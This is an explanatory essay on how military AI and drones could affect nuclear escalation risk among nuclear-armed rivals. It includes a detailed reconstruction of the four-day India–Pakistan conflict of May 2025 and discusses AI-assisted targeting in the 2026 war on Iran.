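# Artificial intelligence, drones and the risk of nuclear escalation between regional rivals

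## How a clash with drones and AI could turn nuclear

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Strategists call two rivals a nuclear dyad, or pair, when both have nuclear weapons and those weapons shape how they deal with each other. Five pairs stand out today: India and Pakistan; India and China; the United States and China; North Korea and the alliance of South Korea with the United States; and Russia and NATO. A war within any of these pairs would probably begin with conventional weapons, including drones. Whether it stayed conventional would depend on decisions made quickly by a few people with incomplete information and, increasingly, with help from artificial intelligence (AI).

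An unmanned system is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with no crew aboard, and a drone is the flying kind. A loitering munition is a drone that circles in search of a target and destroys itself by striking it. All of these can work without AI. An operator can steer a drone by radio while watching its camera, and a cheap long-range drone can fly to coordinates entered before launch. A system uses AI when software does part of the perceiving or choosing, such as recognising a vehicle in a video image or holding course towards it after jamming has cut the radio link. Many of the drones used in war so far have had little AI. In March 2026 Air Force Times reported that Ukrainian drone makers still left the final strike to a person. A developer at one of them, Aero Center, said that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because of camouflage.

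Remote control and AI also pose different dangers. Aircraft have long strayed over borders, but remotely piloted drones make such incidents cheaper and more frequent. AI software that searches satellite images for missile launchers could upset a nuclear balance even if no drones were flying.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguished three uses of AI that can affect nuclear risk. States can use it in the warning, command and communication systems that serve nuclear weapons. They can use it to steer the vehicles that carry those weapons, as Russia reportedly will with Poseidon, an unmanned submarine with a nuclear warhead. Or they can use it only in conventional forces, the case on which the paper concentrated. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said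 that humans will keep control of nuclear launch, but this promise does not cover the conventional software that shapes what those humans believe during a crisis.

### Escalation and the incentive to strike first

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) uses a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, under which a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. One side can therefore escalate a conflict by crossing a threshold it doesn't know the other side has.

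Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when it uses a nuclear weapon to halt an offensive it cannot stop otherwise. It is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but does not foresee how its rival will interpret the act. An air force might send drones against a radar to clear a path for its bombers, unaware that the rival relies on the same radar for warning of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act, for example when a drone loses its navigation and crashes into an ammunition store.

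One crisis can contain all of these. In an example from Johnson, a third party hacks a state's nuclear command system under a false flag, and the victim mistakes the intrusion for the prelude to a rival's first strike. If the victim then launches, it does so deliberately but because of a false belief. Much of the worry about AI concerns decisions of this kind.

Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A little arithmetic makes "incentive" more exact. Suppose a leader thinks that the rival will launch a nuclear attack with probability p. Call the loss from absorbing that attack S. Call F the loss from whatever the rival could still fire after being struck first. Waiting costs pS on average and striking first costs F, so on this reckoning a first strike looks better only if

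p > F/S.

If striking first would halve the damage, the leader has to think the rival's attack more likely than not for a first strike to make sense. If it would cut the damage by 95%, a suspicion of just over 5% is enough. If it would hardly cut the damage, the leader has to be nearly certain. The formula leaves out a great deal, including the moral weight of killing millions of people and the possibility that the crisis passes and war comes later anyway. But it does separate how likely the rival's attack seems from how much a first strike would help, which people often confuse. Time matters as well, because p is a belief, and a leader has more ways to test it in an hour than in six minutes.

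### Five features that separate one pair from another

Alert posture is how quickly a state could launch its nuclear weapons, including whether it keeps warheads on the missiles. Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch within minutes. This allows them to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. A leader who intends to launch before impact has only until then to find out whether a radar or software error caused the alarm. According to SIPRI, China and India typically store warheads apart from deployed launchers in peacetime, which gives their leaders more time to check an alarm. This arrangement carries a risk in a crisis, because a rival that sees trucks leaving a warhead depot may conclude that an attack is near.

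Missiles fired between neighbours have a shorter flight than missiles fired between continents, so with the same nuclear posture, India and Pakistan have fewer minutes to respond to an alarm than Russia and the United States. The time needed to decide also depends on who can order a launch. In France, Russia and the United States the leader alone can do so, whereas China may require the consent of a collective body, which takes longer but gives somebody else the chance to doubt the alarm.

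A promise of no first use is a state's pledge not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy attacks it with them. China and India have made this promise, while Russia and the United States reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. If a rival believes the promise, it is less likely to see a lost battle or a drone raid on an airfield as a sign that a nuclear launch is imminent, so it can wait. But the rival may doubt the promise, because nothing physically prevents a government from breaking it when it is losing a war. The temptation to do so is strongest for the side with the weaker conventional forces.

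Crisis channels, such as military hotlines and agreements to notify each other of missile tests, also affect p. They can let one side explain quickly that the drone over the border had lost its link, before the other side settles on a different explanation, though they don't lengthen a missile's flight time. This works only if somebody answers and the listener finds the explanation credible, and a government planning a surprise attack would offer the same explanation.

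Alliances bring more governments into a crisis, each with its own threshold for escalation. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to protect its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so an attack on a country that has none can still start a nuclear crisis. The rival has to guess the intentions of several governments, and an ally's drone operator can create an incident that the protecting power neither ordered nor knew about. Consultation among allies slows decisions, which is useful in a crisis driven by false alarms, but a small ally afraid of being abandoned may press its protector to act sooner.

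The last feature is how well each side's forces would survive a first strike, which affects F. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If both rivals have one, F is close to S and striking first gains almost nothing. But if one side has few weapons, or the other can find them, F/S falls and even a modest suspicion becomes dangerous. The vulnerable side may also raise its alert level or hand launch authority to officers in the field for fear of losing its weapons, and both steps make accidents more likely.

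In the 1960s the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability–instability paradox: a more stable nuclear balance makes peace less stable at lower levels of violence. If both governments are confident that neither will risk nuclear war, each may feel freer to try a raid, a proxy attack or a limited war, actions for which drones are well suited.

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, describes two readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, which dominates among strategists and officials, fear of nuclear war keeps fighting limited, and small clashes carry a negligible risk of nuclear escalation. On the "brinkmanship" reading, states start small clashes partly because they might escalate, and use that shared danger to extract concessions, so the fighting stays limited only by luck. Johnson favours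 the brinkmanship reading and argues from two fictional scenarios of a war over Taiwan, while acknowledging that they illustrate what might happen and prove nothing. The historical evidence is also thin. Qualitative studies rely heavily on two pairs, India–Pakistan and US–Soviet, and the causation may run the other way, with violent rivalries leading states to acquire nuclear weapons.

### Faster decisions and undue trust

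A decision-support system is software that sorts information, predicts events or recommends actions to commanders. It can mislead in each role. A system that only sorts still determines what a commander sees first and in what words. Prediction works well where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile. It is much less reliable when the software infers intentions from movements, and a nuclear crisis depends largely on intentions. The software may also recommend an action without giving reasons that anyone can inspect. In all three cases people tend to accept the output without checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and they do so more readily when time is short or the data are too complex to go through by hand. SIPRI contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not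 report it as an attack.

AI could contribute to nuclear use even if no machine has the authority to launch. Software flags a pattern as preparation for an attack, analysts pass it on because they have no time to check the reasoning behind it, and the leader receives it as the settled view of the intelligence staff. The estimated probability of an attack rises a little at each step, even though nobody has added any evidence.

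There is also a serious case that AI could reduce the risk of escalation. Commanders have always made decisions on poor information, and much of the danger in past crises came from not knowing what the other side was doing. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysis takes 20, software that does the analysis in one minute gives a leader 19 more minutes to decide. Faster analysis shortens a crisis only if commanders respond by acting sooner.

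In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders largely used the speed of AI to strike more targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes their use of the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir. It merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, ranks targets, proposes which unit should strike and with what, and produces new target lists after reviewing the damage. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said in a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) that AI turned work of hours or days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Patricia Brennan,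 an American air force officer, also gave evidence of AI's benefits in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, citing a general who credited it with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

On the first day of that war, American missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from October 2026, reported that Pentagon investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. The site had once been part of a military compound. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some of the staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir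 responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

In March, officials had attributed the strike to human error and considered new technology an unlikely cause. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since people had left a stale record in the database and other people trusted the software to flag it. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed while the Pentagon withholds its findings. It was still withholding them in late November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

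Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war is evidence only for the early part of the path, where speed and trust allow an error to go uncaught. Between nuclear-armed rivals, a similar error could put a nuclear target on a conventional strike list if an outdated record still listed a missile base as conventional after its owner had moved nuclear warheads there.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's military forces, and in the nuclear context mainly its nuclear weapons and the means of commanding them. States protect those weapons by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them in submarines and on mobile trucks. Hiding works because the searcher has too much ground to watch and too few people to examine the images. AI eases the shortage of people. Software can scan images from many small satellites, compare them with radar and radio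 intercepts, and pass a truck's location to a precise conventional missile before the truck moves. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) is one of several works warning that emerging technologies could profoundly affect second-strike forces.

The prospect of such an attack affects stability before anyone can carry one out. A state that thinks its launchers have become visible has a reason to use them early in a crisis or to disperse them. SIPRI adds that the state with better sensors may grow bolder.

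*The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduced a set of articles that tested this fear for the major powers. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. The articles responded to research suggesting that the prospects for disarming a rival, or at least for limiting the damage it could do, were improving. They examined mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence, and the overall conclusion was that American prospects of limiting damage are "poor and declining". This is partly because, according to Glaser, tens or low hundreds of weapons could inflict damage that might destroy a society, so a large arsenal can lose most of its warheads and still deter.

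A simple calculation shows how much numbers help. Suppose an attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration. If the fate of each launcher is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all n of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

- for 20 launchers, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%;
- for 200 launchers, 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007, or less than one in a billion.

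On average, two of the 20 launchers survive, and 20 of the 200. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each launcher in the small force and 99.95% in the large one, which no general could guarantee against launchers carried on moving trucks.

The result depends heavily on each launcher's survival being independent of the others', and AI is a reason to doubt that it is. Suppose the attacker relies on one tracking algorithm, fed by one group of satellites, that has a 90% chance of finding every launcher and a 10% chance of finding none. Each launcher still faces a 90% chance of destruction, but the attacker now destroys the whole force 90% of the time, whether it has 20 launchers or 200 (given enough missiles to hit them all). In an intermediate case, the attack destroys each launcher with probability 0.99 on a good day and 0.81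 on a bad one, and both are equally likely. The average is again 0.9, but the chance of total success is about 42% against 20 launchers and about 7% against 200.

The average number of surviving launchers is the same in all these cases, but the spread differs. This matters because the first few warheads do a disproportionate share of the damage. An attacker facing 200 independent launchers can count on catastrophic retaliation. With a shared sensor, the same attacker has a nine-in-ten chance of escaping catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance of facing the entire arsenal. Most leaders would still reject that gamble, but one who already believed an attack was coming might take it.

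An attacker that relies on one sensor system to find every launcher could lose sight of them all at once because of a good decoy, a week of cloud or a successful hack. It also cannot rehearse the real attack to learn whether the 0.9 estimate was right. A defender can mix its forces so that one system cannot find them all, since an algorithm trained on trucks does not find submarines. The danger is therefore uneven. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, and is more concerned about smaller, less diversified ones such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. It also thinks worry about American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. Such build-ups make arsenals more survivable, but Acton, in *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, counted them among the things that raise tension between nuclear-armed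 states.

### Cheap first attacks

A government that sends a drone over a rival's territory risks only money, whereas with a crewed aircraft it risks having a pilot killed, or captured and shown on television. Because drones make a first move less politically risky, leaders may approve a flight or a strike that they would have refused if it needed a crew. Drones have this effect even without AI, although software that keeps them on course through jamming makes such missions easier.

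Dar (2026) makes a different argument in *Cost Asymmetry And Escalation Dynamics*, observing that drones have become much cheaper while the systems that stop them have stayed expensive. A defender who uses interceptors faster than factories can replace them must eventually choose between letting some attacks through and escalating, for instance by bombing the launch sites. Dar intends the model mainly for long wars and grants that adaptation and help from allies soften the effect. The model should therefore apply better to a war of attrition like Ukraine's than to a four-day crisis in which neither side runs out of missiles.

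Losing a drone, however, kills nobody, so its owner can let the matter drop, while the side that shot it down has shown resolve without taking a life. Drones may therefore let two governments hurt each other at a low level of escalation and then stop. This restraint does not extend to drone strikes that kill people. On 1 March 2026 an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, and deaths on that scale create the same pressure to retaliate whatever the weapon.

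The net effect of drones on the risk of escalation depends on how many more incidents they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. Nobody has measured either well. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that any one of them escalated, the total risk would rise by about half. If they only replaced air raids that would have happened anyway, the risk would fall.

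### Conventional strikes that look nuclear

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, missiles, sensors or command links. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, and the United States uses nuclear-capable bombers for conventional strikes on ships. An enemy has sound reasons to attack all of these in a conventional war, but their owner could reasonably see such an attack as aimed at its nuclear forces.

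Suppose one side destroys a radar with a conventional strike to protect its aircraft. The other side loses part of its view of incoming missiles, so it has less time to judge the next alarm. Its nuclear forces are also less likely to survive an attack, because they would get less warning. And it has to consider why its radar was attacked, which raises its estimate of p. The attacker may have intended none of these effects. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the aerial attacks that could justify nuclear use, which suggests that at least one government takes the problem seriously.

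AI adds to the risk mainly by increasing the number of targets. A staff that approves a thousand a day has little time to check whether each one also serves a nuclear purpose. SIPRI gives another example, in which an AI-assisted cyberattack hits a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

The danger may be smaller than this suggests. A few conventional strikes on one radar look little like an attempt to disarm a country, which would require many simultaneous strikes, and a state that still has submarines at sea can wait for clearer information before responding. Entanglement may also protect the systems involved, since an attacker who knows that a command post serves nuclear forces has a strong motive to avoid it. Software could help attackers avoid such targets. After Minab, Palantir built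 tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it, and a military could include nuclear connections among those facts. But the attacker has to know which systems the rival uses for both nuclear and conventional forces, and states keep much of that secret, partly to make their nuclear weapons harder to find.

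## India and Pakistan: the four-day conflict of May 2025

India and Pakistan became separate states in 1947 and have disputed Kashmir ever since. They fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and have had half a dozen armed crises since. Between 7 and 10 May 2025 they became the first nuclear-armed states to use drones against each other. The fighting killed fewer than 200 people, perhaps most of them in shelling along the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. On the last day Indian missiles hit air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan's military announced that the body that controls its nuclear weapons would meet. Three hours later the defence minister denied that a meeting was planned.

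### Two doctrines and a few minutes' warning

India has promised since 1999 not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2003 it added an exception for retaliation against chemical or biological attack, which it reaffirmed in 2018, according to SIPRI. Pakistani analysts have other reasons to doubt the promise. Writing in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* days after the ceasefire, Rabia Akhtar pointed to the rhetoric of Indian politicians since 2019, when Defence Minister Rajnath Singh said that future policy would depend on circumstances. But India has little to gain by breaking the promise against Pakistan, because its conventional forces are stronger and it therefore has an interest in keeping a war conventional.

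Pakistan has made no such promise, for the opposite reason. Under a policy it calls full-spectrum deterrence, it threatens to use nuclear weapons in response to conventional as well as nuclear attacks, and it leaves the threshold vague. Its missiles range from the Nasr, a battlefield weapon that can reach 70 km, to the Shaheen III, which can reach 2,750 km. The Nasr has to be deployed close to the front, where Indian aircraft or drones could destroy it early in a war. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, argues that Pakistan stirs up fear of nuclear war partly to bring in the United States, which then presses India to hold back.

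The two arsenals are similar in size: the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, estimated that India had about 190 warheads in 2026, as The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported, and that Pakistan had about 170 the year before. Neither country could count on destroying the other's whole force, so the case for a disarming first strike is weak on both sides, and the greater concern is haste. Analysts have long assumed that both countries keep warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, but India may be changing this practice. It has begun to put missiles in canisters, sealed tubes from which crews can fire quickly, and to send a submarine on occasional deterrence patrols. SIPRI estimated in 2026 that one submarine may now carry a small number of warheads, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. Kristensen and Korda (2026),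 in *World nuclear forces*, also think it possible that India has occasionally put warheads on high alert. India's defence ministry has not responded to the assessment, according to the magazine India's World.

The Pakistani research institute CISS (2026) argues that if India kept its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, this would push Pakistan to raise its own alert level in a crisis and make each side fear losing its weapons before it could use them. The institute has an interest in blaming India for the danger, but its argument is plausible for land-based missiles and less convincing for a submarine hidden at sea.

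Neither government publishes missile flight times, but a rough figure follows from the physics. A ballistic missile that covers a distance R with the least possible energy stays in the air for about

t = √(2R/g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula treats the Earth as flat and ignores air resistance and the minute or so during which the engine burns. For 300 km, the range of Pakistan's Ghaznavi missile, it gives about four minutes. For 700 km, roughly the distance from Islamabad to Delhi, it gives a little over six, compared with about half an hour between Russia and the United States. Radar crews would use up part of that time before anyone reached a telephone. A drone flying at 450 km/h would need more than an hour and a half for the same 700 km. Drones therefore leave time to ask what is going on, and the missiles that may follow them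 do not.

India and Pakistan can question each other mainly through a hotline between their directors general of military operations, who run operations at each army's headquarters. A second channel, between the national security advisers, had lapsed before the crisis. Pakistan tried to revive it by appointing its intelligence chief as national security adviser, but its military later said the two advisers had not spoken directly.

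No ally has promised to defend either state with nuclear weapons, so outside powers matter mainly as arms suppliers and mediators. China is Pakistan's largest arms supplier, Turkey has sold it attack drones, and Israel has sold India loitering munitions. The United States arms both countries and has often mediated between them. A $686 million American package will keep Pakistan's 70 F-16 fighters flying until 2040, and India's defence minister has raised concerns about it with Washington. In Rediff's *Rajnath Raises US' F-16 Package For Pakistan With Hegseth*, an Indian analyst objected that American intelligence agencies have long counted those aircraft among Pakistan's means of delivering nuclear weapons.

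### From the first strikes to the ceasefire

The fullest public reconstruction of the conflict is *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), which the political scientist Christopher Clary finished within three weeks of the ceasefire. Indian officials have since added to the record, and both governments have had reasons to slant their accounts.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus rivers. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure.

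Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff during the conflict, said in an August 2026 lecture that the military chiefs had originally planned to use only drones, loitering munitions and guided artillery shells in Operation Sindoor, India's name for the campaign. According to The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), the prime minister, Narendra Modi, then asked for something "big", and the defence minister added a target at Bahawalpur that only the air force could reach.

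India said the strikes killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they killed 40 civilians. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. The Stimson Center found evidence for up to four losses, all on the Indian side of the border. It found no sign that a crewed aircraft from either country crossed the border during the conflict. After the strikes, India told Pakistan's director of military operations that it had avoided military targets and would stop there unless Pakistan escalated. Both governments could now claim a victory, but Pakistan's leaders apparently thought the downed jets were not enough to deter India in future.

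India said that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India on the night of 7–8 May. Pakistan denied it. In the morning, India sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against air-defence radars and other systems in several parts of Pakistan, and claimed to have disabled a radar at Lahore. Pakistan said it had shot down 25 drones. It acknowledged that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment, and its officials said that a civilian had died.

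The next night followed the same pattern on a somewhat larger scale. According to Indian figures that Business Today repeated in September 2026, Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 locations, from Leh in the Himalayas to Sir Creek on the Arabian Sea. India responded by attacking four air-defence sites with armed drones and claimed to have destroyed another radar. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 48 drones between the evening of 8 May and midday on 9 May.

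On the night of 9–10 May both sides turned to heavier weapons. Pakistan used larger Turkish Yiha-III attack drones and, apparently for the first time in the conflict, short-range ballistic missiles of the Fatah family with conventional warheads. Shortly after midnight Indian defences seem to have intercepted one of these missiles near Sirsa, about 130 km inside India. Around 3:00 a.m. Indian time, India struck Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people in the capital, and it went on to hit at least ten other bases, radar stations and command sites. It used cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, which it developed with Russia. (India denied reports that it had also struck Kirana Hills, a suspected nuclear storage site near the Sargodha base.)

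Satellite images confirm damage at most of the Pakistani air bases India said it had hit, though an American analyst judged that the damage would not disable them. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four places, and nobody has produced images that show more.

India and Pakistan reached a ceasefire over the following day. The times below are in Indian time and come from the Stimson Center, except for the two further waves of Indian strikes, which Chauhan described in 2026, and the start of the ceasefire, which Sood gives.

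| 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:00 | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons |
| 8:30 | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9:15 | Pakistan's director of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
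| 10:00 | India launches more strikes |
| 11:00 | Pakistan's defence minister says that nobody has scheduled a National Command Authority meeting |
| 11:30 | Washington publishes a summary of a call between Rubio and India's foreign minister |
| After 12:00 | Pakistan's mission in Delhi repeats the request for a hotline call |
| 13:00 | India launches another wave of strikes |
| 13:15 | The two directors speak briefly |
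| 15:30 | The two directors agree on a ceasefire |
| 17:00 | The ceasefire takes effect |
| 17:25 | President Trump announces it |

Pakistan's announcement of a National Command Authority meeting was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict, but it came too late to be what first alarmed US officials. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance had called the war none of America's business. By about 9:30 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, he was warning Modi by telephone of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN attributed the change to "alarming intelligence", which it did not describe. Sood connects it partly with reports of a planned National Command Authority meeting, but the public announcement came more than ten hours after the call. American agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing the Fatah missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. If they saw a change in nuclear readiness,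 it happened before Pakistan announced any meeting, and India could not have relied on such announcements for warning.

India said the call went unanswered because its officer was in meetings, but Chauhan has since said, in Business Today's *We had not even executed half of our plans*, that India held out until the afternoon because it wanted a more decisive victory. Hindustan Times' *Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…* (2026) reports that the delay reflected a principle that India should deliver the final strike in any escalation. These are one side's recollections, and The Caravan finds many gaps in them, but what they say about the delay fits the timeline Indian officials gave parliament in 2025.

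For four hours, only one side was available on the two countries' main crisis channel, while missile strikes that could have sent a different message were still hitting Pakistani bases. Pakistan could also communicate through Washington, which may have mattered a good deal. India insists that the two armies settled the ceasefire between themselves, while the State Department called it American-brokered. These accounts are easier to reconcile than either government admits, because the officers made the agreement on the hotline after Rubio had reportedly told India that Pakistan was willing.

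If both sides insist on striking last, neither has a natural stopping point. This exchange stopped partly because Pakistan's leaders seem to have thought they had already hit back hard. They were discussing a ceasefire before anyone could have properly assessed the damage in India, and Chauhan also thinks they believed their strikes had worked. If they had seen more clearly how little the strikes had achieved, they might have found it harder to stop.

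### Replying to an attack that officially never happened

Pakistan's military spokesmen denied any drone attack on India until the final night. Strong evidence, including videos and eyewitness accounts of Indian guns and missiles firing, indicates that something was in the air on the two earlier nights. The evidence on scale is weaker. The Stimson Center found no images of drone debris in India from the mornings of 8 and 9 May, so the figure of several hundred drones is based mainly on India's claims.

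Pakistan's denial led the two publics to count the attacks differently. By noon on 8 May, an Indian who believed the official briefing would have counted an Indian strike, a Pakistani reply and an Indian counter-reply. A Pakistani who believed the official spokesman would have counted two Indian attacks and no Pakistani ones, apart from the shooting-down of the jets and the usual exchange of fire in Kashmir. A day later, the Indian would have counted three Indian attacks and two Pakistani ones, while the Pakistani would have counted three Indian attacks and still no Pakistani ones. India had described its first drone strikes as a response in the same domain and with the same intensity. This made no sense to a public that had heard of no Pakistani drones, and Pakistan's chief military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot".

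Pakistani commanders presumably knew what they had launched, so the denial may not have misled anyone with authority to order a strike. But because they had told the public that they had not yet retaliated, they were still obliged to do so. On 8 May, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that the government should have hit back the night before. On the evening of 9 May, the military spokesman rejected calls to de-escalate and said that Pakistan had so far only been protecting itself. The missile attack began a few hours later.

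Pakistan's reason for denying the flights is unclear. Its forces may have seen them as reconnaissance, since India said the drones were testing its defences and gathering intelligence. They may also have wanted to wait for a larger operation before announcing a retaliation. The use of drones at least made the denial possible, whereas in the 2019 crisis neither country could deny the clash after Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot.

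The denial was probably not the only cause of what followed. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account could see a difference between drones over smaller cities in northern and western India and strikes on Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. Pakistan's leaders had also already decided to keep fighting when they issued the denial. Admitting the drone attack might have satisfied the public, or it might have drawn complaints that the attack had done no damage. It is clear only that, by denying the attack, Pakistan's leaders gave up any political credit for retaliating, which might have let them stop.

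*AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (Khan, 2026) proposes a popular remedy, a special hotline through which the two militaries could quickly establish who sent a drone and why. It would be useful when a drone has strayed or a third party has launched it. It would have helped less in May 2025, because India was already sure who had sent the drones and Pakistan was unwilling to say it had sent them.

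### Radars first, air bases afterwards

India's drone strikes of 8 and 9 May were small, and India presented them as proportionate, but they were also the usual first stage of a larger air campaign. A radar finds aircraft by sending out radio waves, and the Harpy munition homes in on those waves. Cheap decoys, such as the British-made Banshee target drones whose debris was found in Pakistan, can tempt a crew to switch its radar on. The crew must then either transmit and expose the radar to attack or stay silent and leave the battery without radar, so the attacker gains even if the munition hits nothing.

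India had a particular reason to destroy those radars, because its air force had reportedly flown against intact air defences on the first night. According to an Indian naval attaché cited by The Caravan, political leaders had forbidden strikes on military targets, though Chauhan maintains that the air force was free to hit whatever got in its way. Such an order would have been meant to prevent escalation, and it probably contributed to the loss of aircraft. India then used loitering munitions to attack the same defences without risking more pilots.

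It is hard to establish how much the radar strikes helped on 10 May. In 2025 India claimed one radar on each of the two days, but Chauhan now speaks of "a large number" in DNA's *What happened when Pakistan called India, pleading to stop attacks*. Loitering munitions carry small warheads, and satellite images seldom show whether one has wrecked a radar. Indian missiles had also reached their targets on 7 May, before India had hit any radars, so fast cruise missiles might have got through on 10 May anyway. The radar strikes probably did more to protect the aircraft that launched the missiles, and to keep further rounds of strikes possible, than to help the missiles get through.

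Between nuclear-armed rivals, the same sequence can look worse to the side under attack. A Pakistani officer who sees radars go dark for two nights and then missiles hit air bases is watching what could be the start of either a punitive raid or an attempt to disarm the country. Some of Pakistan's nuclear weapons are bombs and missiles carried by aircraft. Nur Khan air base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, though they are more than a kilometre apart. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared for its command system after the strikes. The Stimson Center considered the evidence too thin to show how Pakistan interpreted India's signals.

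A 1988 agreement forbids India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear facilities, and the two governments exchange lists of them every January. The Belfer Center essay concludes that the agreement held for declared sites. The agreement gives no comparable protection to the radars and runways that part of a nuclear force depends on. Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) notes that many of Pakistan's critical military sites lie near the border, so conventional strikes could reach parts of its deterrent much earlier in a future war than in past crises.

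### What AI is known to have done

The best-documented role for advanced software in the conflict is data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors into one picture. India's Akashteer network does this for the army's air defences, combining radar tracks and passing each target to a gun or missile crew that can reach it. This matters when several hundred objects may be in the air, many of them decoys. Indian press reports described attack and surveillance drones hidden among swarms of crude ones, and Indian officials gave Akashteer much of the credit for defeating them.

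It is uncertain how much of this relied on AI. Conventional software can merge radar tracks and assign targets by fixed rules, and there is little public evidence of what machine learning added in May 2025 or how many drones would have got through without it. Chauhan attributes India's faster decisions to commanders "all looking at the same picture", but a good network can provide this without AI. The Harpy finds its target without an operator, but by following a radio signal, as American anti-radar missiles did in the Vietnam War. Pakistan's success against Indian jets on the first night may also have come from linking ground radars, airborne sensors and fighters. Sood cites early assessments that China helped with real-time information during the fighting, and The Caravan criticises Chauhan for playing this down.

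Khan goes further, warning that an AI system in the region might, for instance, misclassify a radar track or accept a false signal and set off a retaliation before anyone checks. These are reasonable inferences from how such systems fail elsewhere, but Khan gives no case from May 2025, and no public account of the conflict attributes a strike to a machine's mistake. The documented errors are human, including television reports of invented victories and a Pakistani claim that six Indian missiles had fallen on India's own territory.

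Chauhan's account supports one concern about speed. India used its faster decisions to keep Pakistan "on the receiving side", as he put it, and to launch two more waves of strikes during the four hours when the hotline went unanswered.

### A limited option, or a way up the ladder

While the drone attacks were still under way, the Indian defence analyst Manoj Joshi told the BBC that drones were a lower-level, and so more restrained, option than fighter jets or heavy missiles, unless they were the prelude to something bigger. Jahara Matisek of the US Naval War College said in the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025) that drones lower the threshold for action, but warned that every drone shot down and every radar blinded could become a flashpoint.

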